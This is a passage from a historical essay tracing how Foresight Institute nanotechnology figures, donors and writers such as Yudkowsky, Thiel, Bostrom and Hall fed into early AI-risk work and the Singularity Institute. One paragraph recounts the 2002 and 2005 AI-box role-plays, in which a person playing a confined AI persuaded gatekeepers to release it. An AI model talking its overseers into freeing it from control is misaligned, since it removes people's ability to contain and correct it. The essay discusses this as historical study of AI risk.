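Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky worried less about existential risk then because he thought "he and only he" knew how to build a beneficial superintelligence. Goertzel said this about 25 years later, having argued against Yudkowsky's views for much of that time, so the "only he" may be unfair. The rest fits the April 2001 notice, since anyone planning to implement the Singularity directly would presumably believe they could do it well.

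Goertzel also recalls that Yudkowsky once came to Webmind, Goertzel's first AI company, and gave a talk about why its staff should stop what they were doing. He gives no date for the talk, so we can't tell from it when Yudkowsky began to worry about other people's AI projects. But it suggests that although Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence soon, he did not want just anyone to build it.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

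Rushing to build superintelligence before nanotechnology makes sense only if superintelligence is the less dangerous of the two. Yudkowsky at first thought it was, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and act on it. Timelines places his change of view between 2000 and 2003, when he came to realise that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. It relies partly on autobiographical essays that he later published on the website LessWrong. People tend to tidy up their own past when they write about it, but he also left dated documents from those years.

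On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" as obsolete. He cited the founding of the institute and "fundamental shifts in AI strategy" that had come from writing the new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". That month he took what he thought would be a short break to write "a small subpaper" about making an AI friendly, but it took eight months. When the Singularity Institute released it for comment in April 2001, it ran to 740 kilobytes, against 360 for everything else in "Coding a Transhuman AI". By length, two-thirds of his text was now about an AI's goals and how to keep them good.

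The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers far more advanced systems, and he thought AI might reach that level quickly because it could rewrite itself and add more hardware, and because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire.

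He therefore ruled out any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He wrote that such measures might work for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also assumed that nobody could hold an AI back by force, and called this assumption "conservative", a word Drexler had used in much the same way at the 1994 gathering.

Yudkowsky thought an AI should ideally do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. He did not want programmers to write down the right action for every case. He imagined a planet where two political parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side was safer.

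He also considered a sceptic's objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into computing hardware and wipe out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that this story frightens an audience only because everyone, including the sceptic, already knows that such an act would be unfriendly. In his view, people judge such things in some complicated inner way, and an AI that fully understood it might not need any cruder rule.

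This reply is incomplete, because an AI could predict exactly what people would call unfriendly and do it anyway. Understanding a standard doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to follow it. Yudkowsky knew that the AI's goals mattered too, and most of the work is about how to design them. But the reply is close to the mistake he later said he had been making, which was to expect good behaviour to come with enough intelligence.

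In March and July 2002 he tested the idea that people could simply keep a dangerous AI confined. He played the AI in a text conversation, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could let it out. Both volunteers, Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, released it. These two rounds of role-play were counterexamples to the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, but they are weak evidence about real precautions, which could require several people to agree before anything is released.

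Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence after his view of it changed. In July 2001 the institute formally launched Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 he wrote on SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. That plan was probably the origin of the long series of essays he later published on the blog Overcoming Bias.

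The purpose stated in the institute's tax filings changed more slowly. Until 2006 it gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it also listed fostering a community of researchers, and in 2010 its aim changed to developing the theory of safe self-improving AI. In 2013, when it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its stated purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, though it still kept open the option of building such an intelligence "as necessary".

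Goertzel still hopes for something like what Yudkowsky gave up. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty", but that he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't quite managed it.

### Two sets of guidelines

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) published its *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on 14 June 2001, exactly a year after Foresight announced the first public version of its own guidelines. The shared date may be a coincidence, since the long work behind the SIAI guidelines came out the next day. Yudkowsky described the SIAI guidelines as recommendations for developing Friendly AI, including design features that developers might soon need to build in to keep their systems compatible with later safety work.

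Both documents advised developers about a technology that did not exist yet. Foresight's drafters and Yudkowsky also both distrusted bans. The drafters had declined to endorse a treaty. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside both "Regulation" and "Relinquishment", Joy's word for giving up dangerous research, and a plus sign beside "Selective Support".

Foresight's drafters hoped to make assemblers safe by limiting what the machines could do, which is reasonable for a device that does not think about its limits. Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would get round any limit, so he worked on its goals instead. His approach requires much more of the designers, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals is not safe, whereas an assembler that can't copy itself stays fairly safe even if its makers have misunderstood ethics.

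Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the institute had neglected politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he called this a "fundamental error". He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any AI rules Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable", and the claim that regulation was unnecessary because a force towards Friendliness was already at work in the most advanced projects. Incompetent regulation is a real danger, but Hibbard had a point, because a careless developer could ignore the institute's guidelines as easily as Foresight's. Foresight's drafters had at least hoped for enforceable law later.

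The Singularity Institute plausibly took the idea for its guidelines from Foresight, but the resemblance between the two sets alone doesn't prove it. They have similar titles, and both reflect a distrust of bans. Yudkowsky also had every opportunity to know Foresight's earlier guidelines, since he was a Senior Associate and wrote for its blog. But his preface to *Creating Friendly AI* introduces the institute's guidelines without mentioning Foresight's.

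There is better evidence that Drexler took notice of Yudkowsky. In an endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, Drexler, identified as chairman of Foresight, credited the Singularity Institute with beginning to fill in one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. The endorsement doesn't show that he changed any of his own plans.

### Where SL4's people went

Some members of SL4, a small mailing list, went on to work in AI safety, and several arguments that matter to the field were discussed there early on. Rolf Nelson used the list to propose a way of deterring a hostile AI. Wei Dai, a cryptographer known for an early design for digital money, debated Yudkowsky on the list and now hosts its archive. Carl Shulman played the gatekeeper in a third AI-box game in August 2005 and also let the AI out. He became a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in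 Oxford.

In April 2004 the institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, announced on SL4 that Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, would join the staff as advocacy director. Anissimov was media director from 2009 and left in January 2013. His job was to explain superintelligence to the public, much as Foresight's first members had explained assemblers.

By 2006 Foresight's founders were appearing at an event that the Singularity Institute helped to organise. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, sent SL4 the press release for the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford that May. It lists Drexler and Peterson as speakers and Thiel as one of the moderators. Peterson was to discuss how to bring humanity and the biosphere safely through the Singularity. The release describes her as a nanotechnology pioneer and mentions no advisory post at the Singularity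 Institute, so it shows contact and a shared subject but not a formal role.

Nanotechnology was still on the programme. Drexler asked whether molecular factories could help build better molecular factories, in a loop that would speed up change. Bostrom asked whether superintelligence would reduce other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. Yudkowsky had earlier given a similar reason for building superintelligence quickly, but Bostrom posed it as an open question.

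Goertzel both worked for the institute and publicly disagreed with it. In 2001 he called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He became the institute's research director in 2007, and a year later a grant from the institute helped launch OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. The institute then lost interest in OpenCog, and in 2010 Goertzel stepped down. That October he published the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". He now leads SingularityNET, wants developers to build general AI quickly and without central control, and expects it to reach human level around 2029.

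Michael Vassar became president of the institute in February 2009 and left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a medical advice company. In 2026 he was Shapira's guest in *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*. Vassar puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 in the tens of percent, yet he called those who campaign to pause AI "bad people". Yudkowsky, by contrast, called in *Time* in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new AI training runs, twenty-three years after he published a plan to hasten the Singularity.

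## Which donors supported both causes?

Peter Thiel is the clearest example of a donor to both causes. He gave money to the Foresight Institute, and in one year he supplied more than a third of the Singularity Institute's income. The other early donors mostly supported one cause or the other. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute's start but had only a slight connection with Foresight, while Jim Von Ehr and Marc Arnold put their money into nanotechnology.

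### The first money

On 1 September 1999, almost a year before he had an institute of his own, Yudkowsky asked where he could read about the early days of Foresight and the Extropy Institute (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky 1999). He wanted to know who had founded them, how they had become non-profits, how they had recruited volunteers and where they had found their first funders. He added that people could surely guess why he was asking, but that they shouldn't take it as a promise. So he was studying Foresight as a possible model for his own organisation, though the message doesn't show how much he copied.

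The Atkinses became Yudkowsky's first funders. Brian Atkins had attended Foresight's "Confronting Singularity" weekend about nine weeks before the Singularity Institute was incorporated, but that probably doesn't explain why the couple funded him. Atkins already wanted to speed up the Singularity when he arrived, and he went home disappointed that so few of the others did. He and Yudkowsky more likely met through the Extropians' email list, where they both posted.

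Foresight's own benefactors had different interests. Von Ehr ran Zyvex, and he and Arnold had pledged the money for the Feynman Grand Prize, which they would have to pay only if someone won. The prize may have drawn attention to nanotechnology, but it didn't fund anyone's salary before then.

### Thiel's gifts and his reasons for them

Thiel's first well-documented gift to the Singularity Institute came more than five years after its founding. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an old Wikipedia article reposted on a blog, the institute completed a $200,000 fundraising drive in February 2006. Thiel, by then one of its advisers, matched up to $100,000 in donations. The institute meant to spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. Thiel therefore helped pay for an event where both of Foresight's founders spoke.

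In May 2007 the Singularity Institute announced a second drive, with $400,000 in matching funds, half of which apparently came from Thiel. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), a post on a life-extension blog, describes him as the funder, but the announcement it quotes refers to "matching fund donors" in the plural. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) mentions a ten-minute video that the institute released with the appeal. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of Foresight, helped raise money for the institute's AI research by giving an interview for the video.

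These were modest sums by Thiel's standards. In 2006 he also pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports anti-ageing research. That was 35 times what he had offered the Singularity Institute in the drive that ended that year. In 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build permanent settlements at sea. By one unofficial tally, his gifts to the Singularity Institute totalled $1.1 million.

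Thiel explained his giving in an interview at the second Singularity Summit, in September 2007, which the magazine Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". His rule was to support work that might benefit everyone but that companies would not fund, because the benefits were spread too widely or were 20 to 40 years away. He thought governments and universities avoided such work because it was unconventional or did not suit anyone's political agenda. He concluded that it was systematically underfunded.

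This is a good reason for a rich person to look at neglected long-term research, and it applies to Foresight's nanotechnology as easily as to AI. It is less useful for choosing among neglected causes. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a field is short of money because its benefits are remote or because the people who understand it best think it won't work.

In the same interview, Thiel rejected Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous technologies. He argued that if virtuous people stopped, worse people would carry on, and only a totalitarian world state could prevent that. The Foresight Guidelines had used a similar argument against a treaty, but Thiel went further and wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". His argument was about who gets the technology first. It didn't address the danger that the institute he was funding had by then spent six years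 describing, that a superintelligence with badly designed goals could be a disaster whoever built it.

### Did Thiel meet Yudkowsky through Foresight?

Foresight had put Thiel and Yudkowsky on the same afternoon's programme in September 2000, and Yudkowsky was due to speak again at a Vision Weekend in 2003. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's designs, spoke at the 2005 weekend in San Francisco. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he recalls meeting "dot com millionaires" there, along with senior people from the defence industry and the occasional congressman. Thiel and Yudkowsky could plausibly have first talked at a Foresight event.

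Thiel's public recollections don't settle the matter. On a Singularity Summit panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, he said he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age. According to The New Atlantis, he added that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". He did not say who had told him about it. In a talk at the Oxford Union, he dated his involvement in "all these things" to about twenty years earlier and described how people saw AI around 2003. That date is after the 2000 gathering but before the first matching drive.

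Other observers credit the Singularity Institute's own fundraising. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* describes the institute growing from one man's personal venture into a professional organisation under its executive director, Tyler Emerson, "culminating in acquiring Peter Thiel as an advisor and patron". Timelines also dates Thiel's arrival as a donor to Emerson's tenure, which began in 2004. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, a year before it completed the first fundraising drive.

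These explanations are compatible, because Foresight could have introduced the two men years before Emerson asked for money. Thiel's contact with Foresight came first, by about five years. That gap makes it hard to treat one afternoon in 2000 as the cause of a gift in 2006. Emerson's work and the institute's move explain the timing better.

### One evening, eight charities

In December 2010 Thiel presented both institutes to the same audience. His foundation invited about two hundred people, many of them wealthy, to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco for an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy". The Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* lists the eight organisations that gave talks of about five minutes each:

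- the Foresight Institute
- Humanity Plus, a transhumanist group
- the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems
- the Seasteading Institute
- the SENS Foundation, which wants to reverse ageing
- the Singularity Institute
- Singularity University
- the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for inventions

Thiel's foundation would match guests' gifts to the eight organisations made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. The journalist Wade Roush calculated in Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* that Thiel might have to pay $1.6 million if all two hundred guests gave $1,000 to each organisation. By the same arithmetic, Foresight and the Singularity Institute could each have received at most $200,000 from Thiel and the same amount from the guests. The actual gifts may have been much smaller.

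Thiel told the guests that "extensive" technologies copy what already works, while "intensive" ones make the best things in the world dramatically better. He admitted that intensive projects tend to look weird because nobody has done them before. New things do often look weird, but so do many bad ideas, and a donor who accepts this argument still has to tell the good ideas from the bad. One guest, who wrote *Breakthrough Philanthropy* (2010) for Benetech, a non-profit that makes technology for social causes, already knew of a fair number of the groups and thought the Santa Fe Institute, the most conventional of them, was probably the best known.

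The evidence that Thiel donated to Foresight also comes from press coverage of the evening, in a *San Francisco Chronicle* article that Foresight reprinted in part. The newspaper didn't report when he gave or how much. Peterson told the newspaper that she would talk about the environmental and medical benefits of nanotechnology, such as tiny devices that repair the body cell by cell. She didn't mention AI, so anyone who gave to Foresight because of her pitch was probably paying for nanotechnology.

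### What Thiel's money paid for, and who else gave

The Singularity Institute's finances are clearest for the year to early 2011. That February, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute and published his notes. The institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36 to 50 per cent of the total. It was spending about $500,000 a year. The four full-time salaries, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky and $60,000 for Michael Vassar, came to about $226,000, slightly less than Thiel had given.

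Luke Nosek, the other PayPal co-founder on Foresight's programmes in 2000, gave later and gave less. He was one of about twenty backers who together put up $125,000 for a matching drive in the summer of 2011. His Foresight connection also came first, by eleven years, and again there is no sign that it led to the gift.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, seems to have come to AI safety by another route. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal of their ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. Their account does not mention Foresight or nanotechnology.

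The staff offered Tallinn and Thiel as their two most impressive endorsers. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel's support and was not persuaded by it, though he thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. He accepted much of the case that an unfriendly AI could be an existential risk, but doubted that this team was the right one to address it. The people he thought best placed to judge the institute's arguments were mostly ignoring them. That also weakens Tallinn's test, because experts who have ignored an argument are unlikely to have a rebuttal ready for a visitor.

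Karnofsky also found that the institute had no immediate plans for using more money. Its staff were still preparing for a project to build a Friendly AI, which they thought might eventually cost several million dollars a year. At that stage Thiel was funding a small research group, and no one was yet paying to build the superintelligence that the institute's founders had set out to create.

### The DeepMind investment

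Thiel's connection with Yudkowsky also led to an investment in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and others founded in London in 2010 to create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), Hagey credited Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel. According to an account on LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel was funding.

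Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, gives Nosek more of the credit for the investment itself. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he described Nosek as an enthusiast who had already championed the rocket company SpaceX at Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, and was looking for the next Elon Musk. Thiel was interested in DeepMind but kept his distance. Other partners disliked that the company was in London, so Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings. Founders Fund paid $2 million for half the company.

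The two accounts are compatible, since Hagey describes how Hassabis reached Thiel and Mallaby describes how the firm decided to invest. Nosek's partners grew more doubtful as the sums increased and asked what DeepMind's product would be. Hassabis thought the question missed the point, because general intelligence would change every product. In the third round, Founders Fund put in some money but backed out of leading it at the last minute. Google later bought DeepMind for about $650 million and, by Mallaby's estimate, spent close to $10 billion on its research over the following decade.

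Foresight's part in this was at most indirect. Both investors had been on its programmes ten years earlier, but the introduction came through Yudkowsky and his conference. The title of Hagey's article also gives one friendship a lot of credit. Thiel told Mallaby that building general AI was the one thing Hassabis needed to do, and Mallaby thinks Hassabis would have been happy to do it at a university if that had been possible. Still, in 2010 most investors thought the plan was crazy, so the early money may have mattered a good deal. Hagey adds that Thiel's later conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI, which Altman now runs.

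### Thiel's second thoughts

Thiel eventually turned against the people he had funded. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of his Oxford Union talk. He remembered the Singularity Institute as a group that had pushed "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" and wanted only to be a little careful. When he got back in touch around 2015, it seemed to him that the group was no longer pushing AI as fast, and that it had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and moved "from transhumanism to Luddite". He thought Yudkowsky confirmed this in an April 2022 post, which said that humanity would not work out how to align AI with human interests and should try to die with dignity.

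Thiel's memory of the early institute is only partly fair. The institute did begin with a plan to hasten the Singularity, but Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, well before the first matching drive. Reason's introduction to its interview with Thiel also described making AI friendly as the institute's chief goal. Thiel may have seen the warnings about AI as a modest qualification to an optimistic programme, while Yudkowsky came to see them as the main point.

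Thiel's language has since become much harsher. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of Hagey's book about Altman, describes Thiel as a mentor to both Altman and Yudkowsky, and quotes him calling AI pessimists "black-pilled and Luddite". In September 2025 he gave a series of private lectures on the Antichrist. According to recordings described in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and to Yudkowsky.

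## Which writers took nanotechnology questions into the study of AI risk?

Nick Bostrom is the clearest example of a writer who took nanotechnology questions into the study of AI risk. He worked out his account of existential risk partly in front of a Foresight audience, and he co-edited a 2008 book that covered both nanotechnology and AI. Josh Hall, a nanotechnologist, took up the ethics of machines.

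### A paper that began at a Foresight weekend

Bostrom had been on the programme for the robotics session in May 2000, and he presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at the April 2001 gathering. He thanks the audience there in the published paper (Bostrom 2002). Soon after the gathering, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a post on the Foresight Institute's blog, he asked readers for comments on the draft and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. It became a journal article instead, in March 2002, when Bostrom was based at Yale.

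In the paper's acknowledgements, Bostrom names Brian Atkins, Robert Freitas and Robin Hanson. He also credits discussions with Bill Joy and with Pat Parker, who had helped to draft the Foresight Guidelines. He drew on the nanotechnology literature as well, citing *Engines of Creation*, *Nanosystems*, version 3.7 of the Guidelines and a study by Freitas of how far replicators could consume the biosphere.

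Bostrom argued that people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, as they usually do with other dangers, because nobody gets a second try. Foresight had given a similar reason for writing rules for nanotechnology before the machines existed.

He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and ranked them roughly by probability. The first six were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
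2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "gray goo"

Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion. He put nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than an "active shield", Drexler's term for a worldwide defence against such machines, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed and the defence didn't. Governments would also find the weapon hard to control, since making it would need no rare isotopes or large factories. Bostrom also used Mark Gubrud's argument, from a paper given at a Foresight conference, that two rival states with nanotechnology would each have strong reasons to keep arming and, in a crisis, to strike first.

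He ranked accidents much lower because engineers could prevent them. Citing the Guidelines, he said engineers could avoid self-replication, make the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature, or design them so that a copying error would almost certainly stop them from working.

Bostrom illustrated a badly programmed superintelligence with almost the same story that Yudkowsky had discussed, in which a machine turns the solar system into a calculator. In Bostrom's version, this happens because the programmers have mistakenly turned a means into a final goal. He also cited a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI.

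Bostrom ranked superintelligence fourth, below nanotechnology, as a cause of sudden extinction, but that ranking understates how much it worried him. He listed it again under "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. He also warned that a small group controlling the first superintelligence might impose its values on everyone else. He did not rank nanotechnology and AI by overall risk. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

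### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom shared the Guidelines' doubt that any ban could stop everyone, and he thought a single violation could be fatal with replicators. But he went further than the Guidelines and concluded that a powerful country or coalition should be ready to use force as a last resort. He imagined a case in which one laboratory had built an assembler, plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and other laboratories were close behind. He hoped most countries would agree to temporary limits and monitoring. If the rest could not be persuaded, the coalition would have to compel them, even if they had attacked nobody.

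Bostrom's other proposal, "differential technological development", has lasted better. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers posed by other technologies. Governments may be unable to stop a profitable technology, but they can affect how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers had nanotechnology weapons. He also wanted to speed up vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons.

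He then applied the idea to superintelligence and concluded that people should want it early, since they would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Once it existed, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he saw was uploading, because nanotechnology would help a great deal if it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human minds.

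Yudkowsky had also hoped that superintelligence would come before nanotechnology. Bostrom may have reached this argument independently, since he cites Yudkowsky on an AI's goals but not on this point.

The argument's weakest assumption is that an unavoidable danger might as well come soon. If researchers get better at specifying an AI's goals, the danger will be smaller in twenty years than it is now. That gain could outweigh the risk of twenty more years of exposure to nanotechnology, especially as nobody has yet built an assembler. The argument also depends on the superintelligence being well programmed, since a badly programmed one would not give useful advice about replicators.

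Bostrom (2009) still paired nanotechnology with AI, citing Drexler on nanotechnological weapons and Yudkowsky on superintelligent machines. That year he began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014), as Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg also traces differential technological development, a principle Bostrom first illustrated with nanotechnology, from Bostrom's 2002 paper to *Superintelligence*, and from there to a 2022 paper that Sandberg wrote with Jonas Sandbrink and others.

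### Hall's virtuous machines

Hall was already working on machine ethics when he wrote his exercise for the May 2000 weekend. *Ethics for Machines* (Hall 2000) opens with Asimov's First Law of Robotics, one of the fixed rules that Hall thought a clever machine would get round. When the final version was ready, the Foresight Institute announced it on its news site with a strong recommendation from Drexler and asked readers whether Hall should expand it into a book. In the same notice, Hall thanked people at the gathering who had read the draft and discussed it with him. His book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* came out in 2007, and he later led Foresight.

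In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of that book, Hall offered an alternative to the story in which a psychopathic AI suddenly appears and takes over. He argued that people have become morally better because they have become smarter, and that even smarter machines should go further and evolve "unselfish genes". He thought these machines would be more honest than people, understand more deeply and be free of our animal heritage. People would gain a new friend and guide, though they would have to work to deserve its company.

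Hall gave a more specific reason in a lecture in December 2006. Early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, so one might take a pawn with its queen and lose the queen on the next move. Hall concluded that a longer planning horizon always leaves an agent better off. This can support ethical behaviour, because an agent that expects to deal with the same partners for years has a reason to keep its promises. But a chess program that looks twenty moves ahead still plays to beat its opponent. Planning ahead favours cooperation with those whose help the agent will need later, and a superintelligence might not need people for long.

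Peter Voss, who had led the session on runaway AI, criticized Hall's paper on different grounds. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, published on the Foresight Institute's site, he faulted Hall for rejecting the possibility of a rationally derived morality, condemning self-interest, and giving too little importance to high-level intelligence.

At Oxford, Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong raised the opposite objection. They defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. As Sandberg explains it, high intelligence does not guarantee good or even moral behaviour. Bostrom and Armstrong weren't writing about Hall in particular, but if they were right, making a machine more capable does not by itself make it morally better.

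The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't refute Hall's prediction about what is likely. But it does mean that his argument needs some process that would reliably produce good machines, and human history is a poor guide to such a process. Whatever moral progress people have made, they made with an inborn capacity for sympathy and among others of roughly equal strength. Hall counted freedom from our animal heritage as an advantage for machines, but that heritage includes sympathy.

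### Two chapters about machines that did not exist

Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote its nanotechnology chapter. According to WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006), they ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in December 2002, as volunteers. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one on AI and one on the biases that distort judgement of large risks.

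In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) set aside most work at the nanometre scale as no global threat and concentrated on molecular manufacturing, which they thought might pose several global risks of "high probability". They saw the main danger in what people would make with it, such as advanced weapons and self-perpetuating replicators, and ranked accidental releases second. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, their abstract for a conference linked to the book, they warned of an arms race leading to global war and thought some form of international regulation might be necessary. They regarded the speed of development as a major unknown.

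Yudkowsky (2008) opened *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* by arguing that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He pointed out that making a star out of hydrogen would be very hard, but astronomers have not embarrassed themselves by promising to do it. AI researchers had a bad reputation because they kept making promises about something they did not understand.

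Yudkowsky also used genetics to explain why people misjudge AI. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, each found independently in half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so complex organs can evolve only from genes that nearly everyone already shares. Human brains therefore have much the same design. People have never had to deal with a radically different kind of mind, so they tend to assume that an AI would want what they want. Yudkowsky urged readers to finish his chapter on biases before continuing, because many biases get worse when information is scarce.

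The two chapters differ largely because different things are uncertain in each. Drexler had used physics to estimate what a molecular factory could do, so Phoenix and Treder could treat it as a powerful tool and apply familiar ideas about war and government. But an advanced AI might choose its own actions, and no similar calculation would reveal its goals.

Phoenix and Treder's method is more useful to a government that wants to know what to prepare for, but it depends on somebody being able to build the factory. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, a study of the technology's likely effects on society, Umbrello and Baum (2018) noted that it did not exist and might not be feasible. Yudkowsky's warning against assuming too early that one understands a technology would have been just as useful in the nanotechnology chapter. His own method has a different weakness, which is that a list of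 biases can show that people's confidence is misplaced but not that the outcome will be bad. For example, someone who pictures AI as too human may also overestimate the danger by imagining it to be as hungry for power as a human tyrant.

### An academic home in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute gave some of these writers an affiliation with the University of Oxford. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of the money funded Bostrom's institute for three years. One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, whom he knew as a fellow Extropian. Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler joined in 2011. The histories by Sandberg and Ough mention no post for Hall, Phoenix or Treder.

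At first the institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. AI became a main subject around 2011. At the institute's conference that January, Hassabis spoke and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated. Bostrom's group then hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. According to Sandberg, many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so the group began publishing regularly at their conferences.

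After *Superintelligence* was published, the funder Open Philanthropy granted the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute's staff grew to about forty. Allan Dafoe started an AI governance team there in 2017. The team left Oxford University in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

By then the institute was in serious trouble with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Both sides seem to have contributed to the conflict. The institute's staff blamed bureaucracy and joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account. But Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there and thought the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".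 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. Oxford suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. By Bostrom's account, the university later said that the email had nothing to do with its decision to close the institute, and that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

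In 2023 the Future of Humanity Institute also held a workshop with Foresight on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's working structure into software. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy.

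## What is exploratory engineering, and does it work for superintelligence?

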